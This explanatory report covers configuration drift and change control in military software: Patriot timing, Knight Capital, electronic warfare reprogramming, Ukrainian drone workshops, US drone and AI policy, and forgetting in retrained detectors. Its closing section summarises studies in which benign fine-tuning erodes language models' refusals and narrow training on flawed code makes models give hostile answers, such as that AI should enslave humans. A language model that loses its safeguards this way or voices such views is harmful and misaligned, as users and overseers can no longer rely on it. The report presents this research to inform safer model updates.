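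Regression tests then check the changed software and the parts it affects, from single modules in a laboratory up to the whole aircraft in flight. The rest of the software keeps its earlier approval, which makes the method affordable. But a regression test can find only problems that appear under its conditions. The Patriot would probably have passed a one-hour test, because its range gate would have moved only 7 metres in that time. The army didn't run an endurance test until after the war.

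Impact analysis also depends on tracing where a program uses a changed value, which engineers can't readily do with the weights of a neural network.

### Correcting servers or replacing them

Operators of large computer systems have automated much of the work that Knight's technician did by hand. One method, *configuration synchronisation*, uses a written definition of how every server should be set up. A tool on each server applies the definition on a schedule, such as every hour, even if the definition hasn't changed. If a technician misses a server or edits one locally, the next run corrects it.

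The method corrects only what the definition covers. Infrastructure as Code explains that teams can't practically define most of what is on a server, so large parts of it can still drift. At Knight, a tool of this kind could have installed the new code on the eighth server within an hour. It would have removed Power Peg only if someone had specified its removal in the definition.

The alternative is never to modify a running server. *Immutable Server* (2013) describes how a team makes each change to a *base image*, a complete copy of the software that the team uses to build servers. The team runs automated tests on the new image, creates new servers from it and destroys the old ones. Any local edits, including those nobody knew about, disappear with the old servers.

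Servers built from the same image can still behave differently, because they need their own data and may take settings from an outside source when they start. The team also has to make sure it has replaced every server. If a technician forgot the eighth one, it would keep running from the old image, though the mistake would be easier to spot because each server should match one known image exactly.

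### Equipment without a connection

These controls depend on a network to different degrees:

| Control | What it needs | If the equipment is isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Part number check | A person or tool at the machine | Works, but the central authority learns the result only when a report arrives |
| Impact analysis and regression tests | A laboratory and an accurate baseline | Works, if the machine really has that baseline |
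| Configuration synchronisation | Regular access to the current definition | Fails to deliver new changes |
| Replacement from an image | A way to deliver the whole image | Works by hand, but slowly |

Synchronisation is the hardest of these to use in the field. A drone could store a copy of the definition and correct itself without a connection, but after three weeks out of contact it would be enforcing a three-week-old definition and might remove a good local fix. It also couldn't detect that the definition was out of date, because it would have nothing newer to compare it with.

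Replacing the whole software image suits isolated equipment better than patching it, since a soldier can carry the image on a memory device. But the image is larger than a patch, and the machine must stop working during installation. A new system that has to fetch its settings from a central server when it starts may not work at all at a remote site.

The Patriots in Saudi Arabia were isolated in this sense, because the corrected software had to travel by air and road. Until it arrived, the project office could deliver only advice quickly, which made its failure to state a time limit more serious.

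### Threat data on a separate track

Military aircraft carry electronic warfare equipment that detects radar and other signals, identifies their source and may respond, for instance by jamming. An adversary can alter its signals at any time, so the equipment needs frequent updates. During the Cold War, an update could take weeks to months, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The equipment can be updated faster if the part that changes often is separate from the rest. The *operational flight program* is the core software that runs the equipment, and the *mission data file* holds information about signals the equipment may encounter. When an enemy radar changes its pattern, engineers can often add the new pattern to the file without changing the program.

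Civil aviation has a comparable category, *user-modifiable software*, which an airline may change within approved limits without further review by the authority. The FAA required a barrier to stop those changes from affecting the rest of the software. It also warned against testing each adjustable setting separately when several could affect safety together. Testing every combination was usually impossible, so the FAA generally accepted only sets of values that had been tested together.

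The US Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) assigns the writing of mission data to central reprogramming centres, not to individual units. The process usually begins when intelligence analysts notice a changed signal or an aircrew reports that its equipment responded wrongly. A wing's electronic warfare officer can send a change request to the wing's major command, which validates it and assigns the work to a centre.

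The centre analyses the problem and tests in the laboratory how the new signal affects the equipment. It then decides with the command whether to do nothing, change tactics, reprogram the equipment, or alter or replace the hardware. Routine changes wait for the next scheduled update. Urgent changes should reach the field within 72 hours, and staff work on emergencies around the clock. The centre starts work without waiting for intelligence agencies to confirm a threat.

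Meanwhile, the centre sends units a message describing the weakness and recommending interim measures, such as different tactics. A comparable message to Patriot crews would have been an instruction to restart their systems every eight hours.

Delivery still depends on the units, which have to retrieve messages from a distribution system. Staff must contact them by voice when a message is critical. An instruction from the 8th Fighter Wing (2013) names a classified network as the main way to receive the data. The last step can be manual. For the Chinook helicopter, *Operational Flight Program/Mission Data File Uploading Procedures* calls for two mechanics with a portable loader, who first check the version numbers of the program and the data file against the unit's documents.

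The air force wants faster updates, and its 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, formed in 2021, aims to complete one in three hours. Breaking Defense reports that some older systems use custom software or data formats that make this much harder. One of the wing's squadrons has adopted a quicker process built around a "Mission Data Risk Matrix", according to Air Combat Command. Automation may help, but the wing's commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, said he was "not sold yet" on the available tools (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram*).

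### Where the separation breaks down

A change to the data file can alter the aircraft's behaviour even when the program stays the same. A wrong entry could make the equipment ignore an enemy radar or treat a friendly one as hostile. The centres therefore include data on American military and commercial signals as well as enemy ones, and even a data-only change needs laboratory tests.

The program and data file also have to be compatible, and a file that works with one version of the program may not work with another. A fleet with three versions of the program and four of the data file has 12 possible pairs. The version check on the Chinook guards against mismatched pairs, as long as the unit's documents are correct.

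If a threat uses a kind of signal that the program cannot process, new data is not enough. Engineers have to change the program itself, and the operational centre must involve a separate support centre. RAND, a research organisation that advises the air force, notes that reprogramming can include software code and firmware as well as data. The speed of a data update is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the air force can respond to threats that require a program change.

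Newer equipment makes the boundary harder to maintain. In 13 test flights in 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners changed mission data during flight and uploaded new apps. An app is code, so it can change how the equipment processes signals as well as which signals it recognises. The apps in these tests at least came through the 350th Wing's own app store, which gives the wing a place to test and record them.

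RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* examines a further step, in which machine-learning algorithms on the aircraft learn to counter new threats in flight. The study found that threats now require much faster updates than the existing process was designed to deliver, but the central organisation would still have important roles. Two aircraft that met different signals could land with different responses that no laboratory had tested. A reprogramming centre could then collect what each aircraft had learned, test it, and decide whether to send it to the rest of the fleet or delete it.

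## Who is changing drones and military AI in the field now?

Ukrainian brigades modify drones in their own workshops and get little central help testing the changes or sharing them with other units. Since 2025 the Pentagon has been trying to give American units similar freedom. Both countries have made changes easier to approve, but their new rules do much less to record which software each drone carries.

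### Inside a Ukrainian workshop

In June 2026 ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, described a workshop where the Korsar battalion of the 38th Marine Brigade prepares FPV (first-person-view) drones, which pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera. The drones arrive from the factory mostly assembled, and the workshop modifies almost every one. One soldier handles assembly and soldering, and another looks after signal repeaters and ground equipment. A third, call sign Manuti, installs the firmware and tests the result.

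The team checks each new drone's components and firmware, corrects any faults and tests the drone before a mission. These checks are a local version of the audit and testing that a programme office would do, but they cover only the workshop's own drones.

Manuti pays particular attention to the *PID settings*, three numbers that determine how the flight controller reacts when the drone departs from the movement the pilot wants:

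correction = (P × current error) + (I × accumulated error) + (D × rate of change of the error)

If P is too low, the drone responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, it overshoots and starts to shake. Good values depend on the drone's weight, motors and propellers, so a heavier battery can spoil settings that worked before. Manuti warned that loading different firmware also ruins the control. Two drones that look identical can therefore fly differently, and a pilot who borrows one from another unit may not find out until it is in the air.

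Nearly every Ukrainian brigade has a workshop or laboratory of this kind, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's army breaks own R&D rules to stay alive*. Much of their work responds to jamming, which can change from week to week. Valentyn Prokopchenko, a soldier in the 13th Khartia Brigade, said a drone very rarely works as delivered, because both sides keep changing the frequencies they use and jam. Workshops also rewrite firmware to remove weaknesses, and units work with manufacturers to keep improving optics, munitions and their release mechanisms.

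Some workshops modify drones from different manufacturers to make them more alike, so that the brigade can use them more easily. This reduces drift within the brigade but moves each drone further from its factory baseline.

There is much better evidence of changes to radios and firmware than of changes to AI. Manufacturers are trying to make target acquisition systems work at longer range, but neither ArmyInform nor Euromaidan Press describes a workshop retraining a target-recognition model.

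### From tolerated to authorised

For most of the war, this work broke the rules. Viktor Kevliuk, a retired Ukrainian colonel, told Euromaidan Press that the armed forces' structure does not provide for research and development units. That job officially belongs to two military institutions and a department of the defence ministry. Commanders tolerated the workshops because the army could not function without them. Glen Grant, a retired British colonel who advises Ukraine, said units "just do it" because they could not get their ideas through the general staff and the ministry in a sensible time.

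The ministry has since authorised one part of the work, rebuilding drones from different components. A unit used to need permission from the Logistics Forces Command and several paper documents to do this. Under the reform announced in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Simplified write-offs of equipment and streamlined UAV reconfiguration*, it needs one document, an *act of change in technical condition*, which its own commander approves without endorsement from anyone higher. The unit may use any components it considers necessary.

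The rules also cover ground robots and unmanned boats. According to BRDO's *Write-off of military property* (October 2025), the only aerial systems they cover are Class I, the lightest category. BRDO helped draft the reform, but the ministry's wording is looser and covers aerial systems "including" Class I.

From 1 January 2026, Ukrainian military units can buy drone components with their general funds as well as a special fund, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Military units will be authorized to procure drone components*. Previously, they could use only the special fund, even if they had other money available.

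Ukraine's government has relaxed *codification*, the approval of a product for military supply. It revised the procedure for tactical drones in December 2024, as the Ministry of Defence's *For the attention of manufacturers of weapons and military equipment* explains, and made further changes on 2 March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, sk.ua's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, manufacturers no longer need the state to confirm an urgent need for a product. They write and approve their own technical specifications, which go into a state register.

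The state can also buy tactical drones without its standard quality assurance. The manufacturer instead issues a quality certificate and takes full responsibility for the drone's performance, safety and condition.

The manufacturer therefore sets the baseline and certifies that the drone meets it. Once a workshop replaces the radio and firmware, the certificate no longer matches the drone. The law firm's summary does not cover who is responsible for the modified drone. The commander who approved the change is the obvious candidate, but he may have no evidence beyond his workshop's tests.

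### What the Ukrainian act records

The act of change is part of a system for tracking military property. The rules are in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Про затвердження Інструкції з обліку військового майна у Збройних Силах України* (2017), an order approving the instruction on accounting for military property. As amended to 2024, it requires units to record property by quantity, condition, serial number and value. Units normally grade condition using up to five categories, from new and unused to beyond economic repair.

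If a workshop fits a new radio and loads new firmware, the act should account for the radio because it is a component with a price. The firmware doesn't change the number of drones or their serial numbers, and the drone stays in the second category, for equipment in use and fit for its purpose. The instruction has included a definition of "computer program" since December 2023, but none of the four measures has a place to record a version number. The ministry's announcement of the reform mentions antennas, circuit boards and batteries, but not software.

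A unit could still choose to record the firmware version on the act, but the act mainly explains where parts went. When a unit writes off a reconfigured drone that it has lost or used up, it must attach the act to the file so that accountants can see why the drone's radio differed from the one it was delivered with. A pilot who takes over a reconfigured drone may never see the act.

Soldiers had complained that the old accounts did not show what was usable. According to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense plans to change the rules*, the ministry studied the problem with 70 units before the reform. One commenter on a deputy minister's post about the results wrote that drones with out-of-date frequencies or control problems still filled the "received" column in the warehouse. This is a single online comment, but it describes a familiar problem in which a count of drones is correct but doesn't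 show how many of them work.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Про затвердження Змін до деяких нормативно-правових актів Міністерства оборони України* (2026), an order issued in March, requires more detailed records when units dismantle an unmanned system, with the drone, its control equipment and its components listed separately. But it abolishes the technical condition act for transfers of drones and their components. A handover is when the next crew most needs to know what a workshop has changed. The act may not have covered firmware, but a unit could have used it to pass on a warning.

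BRDO expects the reform to prepare the way for fully digital property accounts. The ministry could add a field for firmware versions to these records at little extra cost, but somebody would have to check the entries against the drones.

### Russian practice

Russia appears to make more of its changes centrally. Prokopchenko told Euromaidan Press that he sometimes sees Russian drones with improvised additions, such as an extra camera, and considers them primitive. He thinks the important innovations come from large manufacturers and units such as Rubicon, a centre for unmanned technology. In his view, these organisations settle for a design that is good enough and produce it in very large numbers. They often copy Ukrainian ideas after a delay, but were ahead with drones guided by fibre-optic cable.

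A few designs made in large numbers should be easier to track than hundreds of local variants. But Prokopchenko sees the drones that reach his part of the front, not the Russian army's records. Grant inferred from the speed of Russian adaptation that front-line units must send good feedback to designers, but admitted he did not know how. This evidence is too limited to show whether Russia knows the configuration of its fleet.

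### The American drone memorandum

On 10 July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). It covers drones in Groups 1 and 2 of the American classification, which weigh up to 55 pounds (25 kg).

Hegseth wanted a new way of buying drones that would make "24-hour modifications by frontline personnel" possible, but that statement did not itself permit soldiers to alter them. He immediately gave officers at the rank of colonel or navy captain the power to authorise small drones to operate, and to buy, test and train with them, including prototypes and airframes that their own troops have made. These officers can't delegate this authority further.

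Hegseth also told the services to change or delete internal policies that overregulated small drones. The army's ban on modifying equipment without a work order might be one of them, but he did not mention it.

The memorandum exempts Group 1 and 2 drones from airworthiness requirements, "with few exceptions" that it does not list. It also exempts them from *materiel release*, in which officials confirm that equipment is safe and supportable before issuing it to units. Hegseth reasoned that small drones resemble munitions more than expensive aircraft, so they should be cheap and quick to replace. The comparison supports treating drones as expendable better than it supports modifying them. Armies normally buy ammunition in lots made to one specification and test samples from each lot, and they don't expect soldiers to redesign it.

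The services must also account for these drones as consumables instead of durable property. An army usually keeps a record of each durable item and holds somebody responsible for it. It counts consumables by quantity and often does not track individual items after issue. This saves work for a drone that may fly only once, but it also removes the property record in which a clerk might have noted the drone's configuration. The memorandum does not replace that record.

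The Blue List is a central register of approved drones, components and software. The department planned to turn it into a digital platform with test results, user ratings and lessons from training. This would help a unit choose a radio, but the list describes types of equipment and doesn't record what is installed on each drone. Troops who build a drone from critical components on the list don't need to have the finished drone certified, so that combination of parts may not have been tested by anyone outside the unit. Civil aviation has the same problem with combinations of separately approved changes.

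### Firmware in hours, models overnight

Hegseth also said the department would adopt a "continuous-adaptation model". Troops would assemble drones from commercial parts with interchangeable payloads and software. They could update firmware within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a quick authorisation from their command. The drones would log data daily for "nightly model retraining and modification".

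The automated check is a sensible defence against malicious or corrupted code, but it would not show whether the drone still flies well or recognises the right vehicles. New firmware with poor PID settings could pass, because nothing in it is malicious. The memorandum specifies no test for retraining, although training on new data can damage abilities the model already had.

Nightly retraining could also produce versions faster than anyone could test them. If 20 units each retrained their own copy of a model every night, they would produce 600 versions in 30 nights, compared with 30 if one centre combined all the data and sent every unit the same model. The memorandum does not specify which arrangement is intended.

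Another of its rules makes the central arrangement harder by requiring drones that a colonel authorises to stay on closed networks, separate from the department's own. This limits the harm a compromised drone can do, but a central office could not query those drones directly to find out which version they have. Somebody would have to carry the data across, as with the corrected Patriot software.

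The published rules of the two countries treat the same changes differently:

| Event | Ukraine | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A unit fits a different radio | The unit commander approves an act of change | A colonel or equivalent may authorise the drone; the Blue List shows approved parts |
| A unit loads new firmware | The property accounts have no place for the version | A security check and command authorisation come first |
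| A unit retrains the model | The reform does not mention it | The department plans to do it nightly, with no stated performance test |
| The drone is lost | One write-off act covers the unit's launches that day | The services account for it as a consumable |

### New AI models within 30 days

A second American policy concerns changes made centrally. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out an AI strategy to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The ability to meet this target would be a "primary procurement criterion". The strategy also includes GenAI.mil, a project to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models.

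If everyone received the new model on the same day, this would be a change of baseline rather than drift. There would still be at most a month for testing before deployment, and units would have to recheck any prompts or other local additions they had made for the old model.

The strategy lists test and evaluation, certification and authorisations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate where they slow fielding. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Those requirements could in principle include internal policies such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, though the strategy does not name it. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend.

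He gave no estimate of either risk. His judgement may well be right for a model that summarises logistics reports, since a person can check the summary and mistakes are usually reversible. It is much harder to defend for software that helps select targets, which the strategy also covers.

### Fewer independent testers

The department shrank its independent test office shortly before it adopted these policies. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees trials of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to reduce its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

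GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the number of posts had recovered only to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment programme had 9 of its original 10 posts, but the land warfare team had 5 of 19. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 35%.

Some of those programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. According to GAO's summary, the remaining staff still had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They told the auditors that one gap was in electronic warfare, which includes jamming, a main reason for modifying drones.

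As of February 2026, the office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster acquisition route. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but Military Times stresses that the auditors did not confirm a case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected problem.

GAO's figures show that the Pentagon created more ways to skip or shorten tests while employing fewer people who could point out when a test was necessary. The figures cover the oversight of acquisition programmes, not changes made by units, so they do not measure how well anyone tests a modified drone.

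### How far have the American orders gone?

The cuts to the test office are the best-documented part of this programme, and the evidence on drones is weaker. Hegseth's July 2025 memorandum set a goal of giving every squad low-cost, expendable drones by the end of 2026. But in September 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department still faced severe technical and structural bottlenecks in buying and deploying affordable drones. It described no unit that retrained models overnight or updated firmware within hours. Those parts of the memorandum are therefore safer to treat as plans than as a description of current practice.

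On 30 September 2026 Hegseth responded to the slow progress by announcing an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together, with a target date of 1 October 2027. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and plans to move decisions and money closer to front-line units. The team's chief executive is Owen West, the official named as the contact on the 2025 memorandum.

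The US Army is setting up its own command for unmanned and autonomous warfare, the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. A memo of 1 October directed the vice chief of staff to establish it, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026) reported the plan the next day.

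The joint command does not yet exist. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for consulting Congress by the end of December and nominating a commander by 7 January 2027. A command of this type needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

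A single headquarters could keep the shared record that Ukraine lacks. Whether this one does may depend on how the department judges its staff. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) summarises an open letter in which the project's leaders promised to measure success by how quickly a battlefield problem gets a working, scalable solution. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision". Under the 2025 memorandum, the department rates contracting officers on speed, flexibility and responsiveness, and under the AI strategy it measures how fast projects deploy. An officer could do well on all these measures without knowing which firmware any drone carries.

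### The case for speed

A modification that arrives late may be useless. If the enemy changes its jamming every week, a fix has about seven days of useful life, and each hour of testing uses up some of it:

| Time spent on testing | Share of a seven-day useful life lost |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 14% |
| 3 days | 43% |
| 7 days or more | 100% |

Even the US Air Force's 72-hour target for urgent changes to electronic warfare data would take up nearly half the week. While it waited, a brigade would fly drones that it knows the enemy can jam, and its soldiers might have to do dangerous work that a drone could have done. Ukraine's old requirement to get permission from the Logistics Forces Command was therefore poorly suited to radio changes.

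A mistake with a small unarmed drone also usually does little harm. If a new radio setting fails, the unit loses a drone it may have expected to lose anyway. An FPV drone that explodes on its first mission doesn't accumulate years of undocumented repairs, as a truck or helicopter can.

These are strong reasons to let units change radios quickly. They apply less well to changes that could make a drone attack the wrong target or explode near its crew, because a mistake there would do much more harm than losing the drone. The argument that drones don't last long is also limited, because the workshop keeps the firmware file after a drone is destroyed and will load it onto the next hundred. For expendable drones, recording which firmware and settings went onto each batch would be more useful than keeping a detailed history of every drone, and much less work.

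### What speed can cost

Without a shared record, units waste some of what they learn. Kevliuk asked Euromaidan Press' readers to imagine that 20 corps had each developed a new model, and wondered what requirements the designs would meet beyond those of each corps' own commanders, and what the army should do with them next. The variety also slows the people who make the changes. Manuti told ArmyInform that the large number of models and configurations was the biggest problem in FPV production. He wanted the country to choose a few effective models, standardise their equipment and settings, and make more of them, so that his workshop could work faster.

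Quick changes to a drone's arming are more dangerous. Hegseth's 2025 memorandum gives weapons review boards up to 30 days to answer a request to arm a small drone. A unit that could modify its drones every 24 hours might make 30 changes while it waited. Most would not matter to the board, but a new power supply or firmware version could affect when the warhead becomes live, and the board would then be approving a version of the drone that the unit no longer had.

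An ordinary radio change could cause friendly fire. A unit that moves its drones to a new frequency may put them in a band that a neighbouring unit jams, or make them look like enemy drones to soldiers who identify drones by their signals. A wrong identification setting contributed to the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown.

Neither ArmyInform nor Euromaidan Press reports an accident of either kind caused by a field modification. This is weak evidence that such accidents are rare, because the Ukrainian write-off procedure would not readily reveal them. One write-off act covers every drone a unit uses up in a day, photographs are required only if they exist, and officials may not ask for documents beyond a fixed list. If bad firmware brought down three drones and jamming brought down seven, the act could show only that the unit had used ten.

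## What does a small change to a trained model do to its behaviour?

A small change to a trained model can alter its behaviour in ways nobody intended, and the size of the change doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect. In a 2026 experiment, researchers retrained a drone detector on pictures of tiny, distant drones, and it lost 90% of its ability on the pictures it had learned first. Other changes did little harm, or did harm that a simple precaution reduced. A crew that retrains a model will usually test the ability it wanted to improve, so it may not find out whether the model's other abilities have suffered.

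A change impact analysis can trace the side effects of a change in ordinary software, but not in a neural network, because the network uses most of the same weights whatever an image shows.

### Two tasks that share one weight

A hypothetical detector has a single weight, *w*. It measures an object's contrast with its background on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies the contrast by *w* to get a score. If the score is at least 0.80, the detector reports a vehicle.

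In daylight, a vehicle has a contrast of 0.50 and a shed has 0.30. With *w* = 2 they score 1.00 and 0.60, so the detector gets both right. In snow, a vehicle painted white has a contrast of 0.25, so it scores 0.50 and the detector misses it.

The crew therefore trains the detector on pictures of vehicles in snow, with a target score of 1.00. This pulls *w* towards 4, because 0.25 × 4 = 1.00. Suppose each training step covers half the remaining distance:

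| Training step | *w* | Vehicle in snow | Shed in daylight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50, missed | 0.60, ignored |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.75, missed | 0.90, reported as a vehicle |
| 2 | 3.50 | 0.88, found | 1.05, reported as a vehicle |
| 3 | 3.75 | 0.94, found | 1.13, reported as a vehicle |

After one step the detector still misses the vehicle in snow, but it already mistakes the shed for a vehicle. The training pictures contained no sheds, so none of them counteracted the change to *w*. A test on snow pictures alone would show only improvement.

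Adding pictures of sheds would reveal the conflict but not resolve it. To find the vehicle in snow, *w* must be at least 3.2 (0.80 ÷ 0.25), but to ignore the shed it must be below 2.67 (0.80 ÷ 0.30). Changing the threshold would not help either, because the shed has more contrast than the white vehicle and so always scores higher.

A second weight solves this. If the detector uses *w* + *v* in snow and *w* alone otherwise, then *w* = 2 and *v* = 2 give the right answer in both conditions, as long as somebody switches *v* off when the snow melts. Real networks have millions of weights, usually enough for both tasks. But training is likely to keep the old ability only if it includes a penalty for losing it.

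### Six kinds of change

Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, classify 48 ways of changing a trained model. They describe each by what it alters, its goal, the data it needs, how long it lasts, how much of the model it affects and which types of model it suits. The table applies their approach to the changes a drone unit might make:

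| Change | What it alters | How to reverse it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Restore a saved copy of the old weights | The new task, the old tasks and any safety behaviour |
| Adapter | Adds weights beside the original file | Remove the adapter | The same, with the adapter on, and the switching between adapters |
| Quantisation | The precision of the weights | Go back to the original file | Each compressed copy, against the original |
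| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | Go back to the separate models | Every ability wanted from each model |
| Prompt | The text the model reads | Restore the old text | The whole system's behaviour with the new text |
| Threshold | The cut-off applied to the scores | Restore the old number | Missed and false detections at the new value |

The threshold row is an addition, because Afdideh and colleagues leave out output filters and rules applied after the model runs. They accept that such controls may still matter to regulators.

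Most of these reversals work only if somebody kept the old file. Even then, restoring it may not bring back the old system if other settings have changed since, as happened when Knight Capital put old code back on its servers.

### Retraining a detector for smaller targets

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) describe an experiment close to what a field unit might do. They trained a detector to find drones in thermal images, using three collections of images in turn. The first showed drones of ordinary size, and the second covered a wider range of distances and conditions. In the third, 87.9% of the drones were tiny, 11.9% were small and practically none were large. The type of camera and the object to find stayed the same.

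The researchers retested the detector on the first collection after each later stage. By the end, its score had fallen by 0.605 on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections. This was the 90% loss. Almost all of the drop (0.572) happened in the third stage. The detector's ability to detect large drones fell to nearly zero during the first pass through the new images.

The weights had hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues compared them before and after with a measure that equals 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, and got 0.987. Someone comparing the two files would have thought the models were nearly identical. The researchers suspect that the old ability decayed because the new images contained no large drones to reinforce it, and that direct overwriting, as in the toy example, played a smaller part, though they present this only as a possible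 explanation.

Mixing in 300 earlier images, chosen to cover four sizes of drone, reduced the loss from 0.605 to 0.311, or about 46% of the original ability. Choosing the images at random within each size reduced it further, to 0.221, or about a third. The researchers ran each version only once, so it is uncertain which method is better, but both had small drawbacks compared with the ability they preserved.

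During the second stage, Nguyen and colleagues used *distillation*, which penalises the new model when its outputs differ from those of a frozen copy of the old one. The detector kept 95% of its original ability in three separate runs. However, they did not repeat that stage without distillation, and the second collection was fairly similar to the first, so the detector might have kept most of its ability anyway.

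Other vision research also shows large losses and large differences between methods. *DuET* (2025) covers detectors that must learn new kinds of object in new conditions, such as moving from day to night. Plain retraining kept less than 1% of the earlier ability, while the paper's own method kept about 87%. Standard countermeasures to this loss can fail. In *Dual-Stage Invariant Continual Learning under Extreme Visual Sparsity* (2026), several of them left a detector's score below 22% on its earlier images, although with one of these the detector scored nearly 47% on the new images.

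Some results are much more encouraging. *IncSAR* (2024) describes a system that recognises targets in MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles. It learned new vehicle types two at a time, without keeping the old images, and its accuracy dropped by only 0.78%. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models forget less when the conditions change but the list of objects stays the same. This suggests that a unit's model would forget less when retrained for snow than when retrained to recognise a new type of vehicle. However, the thermal detector forgot nearly everything even though it had only one type of object to find.

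*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting* (Gandhi and Gandhi, 2025) is the strongest report of no forgetting, but its result is also the hardest to accept. Gandhi and Gandhi retrained a small, widely used object detector to recognise six kinds of fruit. As they retrained more layers, its score on fruit rose from 67.5% to 77.3%, while its score on the original 80 kinds of object stayed at 0.367. They had kept the original output layer for the old objects and added another for fruit, which should reduce interference. But a score identical to three decimal places is surprising if the old output layer depended on the altered layers. Detecting the original objects may have used only parts of the network that training had not changed.

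A unit that wants to retrain a detector should therefore have a few hundred labelled pictures from the original conditions, to mix into the training data and to test the retrained detector. A brigade that receives only the weights will not have these pictures unless the developer supplies them.

### Harmless training can weaken safety behaviour

Language models offer another way to measure side effects. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and a user who later fine-tunes a model for ordinary work has no reason to change this behaviour. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether such fine-tuning changes it anyway.

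They fine-tuned two models of the time on widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, normally with a single pass through the data. Before and after, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. A third model, GPT-4, scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share that received the worst score:

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
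| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (pictures and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

All five combinations got worse. The decline was larger for some categories of request than for others, so an average could hide a serious loss in one category. These models are now old, but the effect has also appeared in newer kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it in three models that process sound.

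*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why later training can easily disturb a model's safety training. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of a reply and to depend on a small part of the weights. The content of the new data also matters, including how closely it resembles the safety training data.

Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. With 250 examples, the share of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding more examples brought little further benefit. The share was 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, still far above the original model's 5.5%.

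### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Training on a narrow task can also produce bad behaviour that is absent from the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this in 2025, and call it *emergent misalignment* in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

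In control experiments, models did not change in this way when they were trained on secure code, or on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for flaws, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the examples seem to show matters more than the code itself.

The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the team picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. They repeated the experiment with 240 new prompts and found the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. Those two had more than 200 billion weights each, far more than a drone's onboard computer could run.

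Smaller models can also become misaligned, however. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a model with 70 billion weights whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice. Training data therefore seem to matter as well as model size.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early prevents unrelated misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the new skill usually came first. In five of the seven training runs that produced the misbehaviour, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues tracked a different model with 32 billion weights, in which the skill and the misbehaviour kept increasing together, and they doubted that early stopping would be enough. A team that tries early stopping has to test for unrelated misbehaviour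 throughout training, because progress on the task won't show when to stop.

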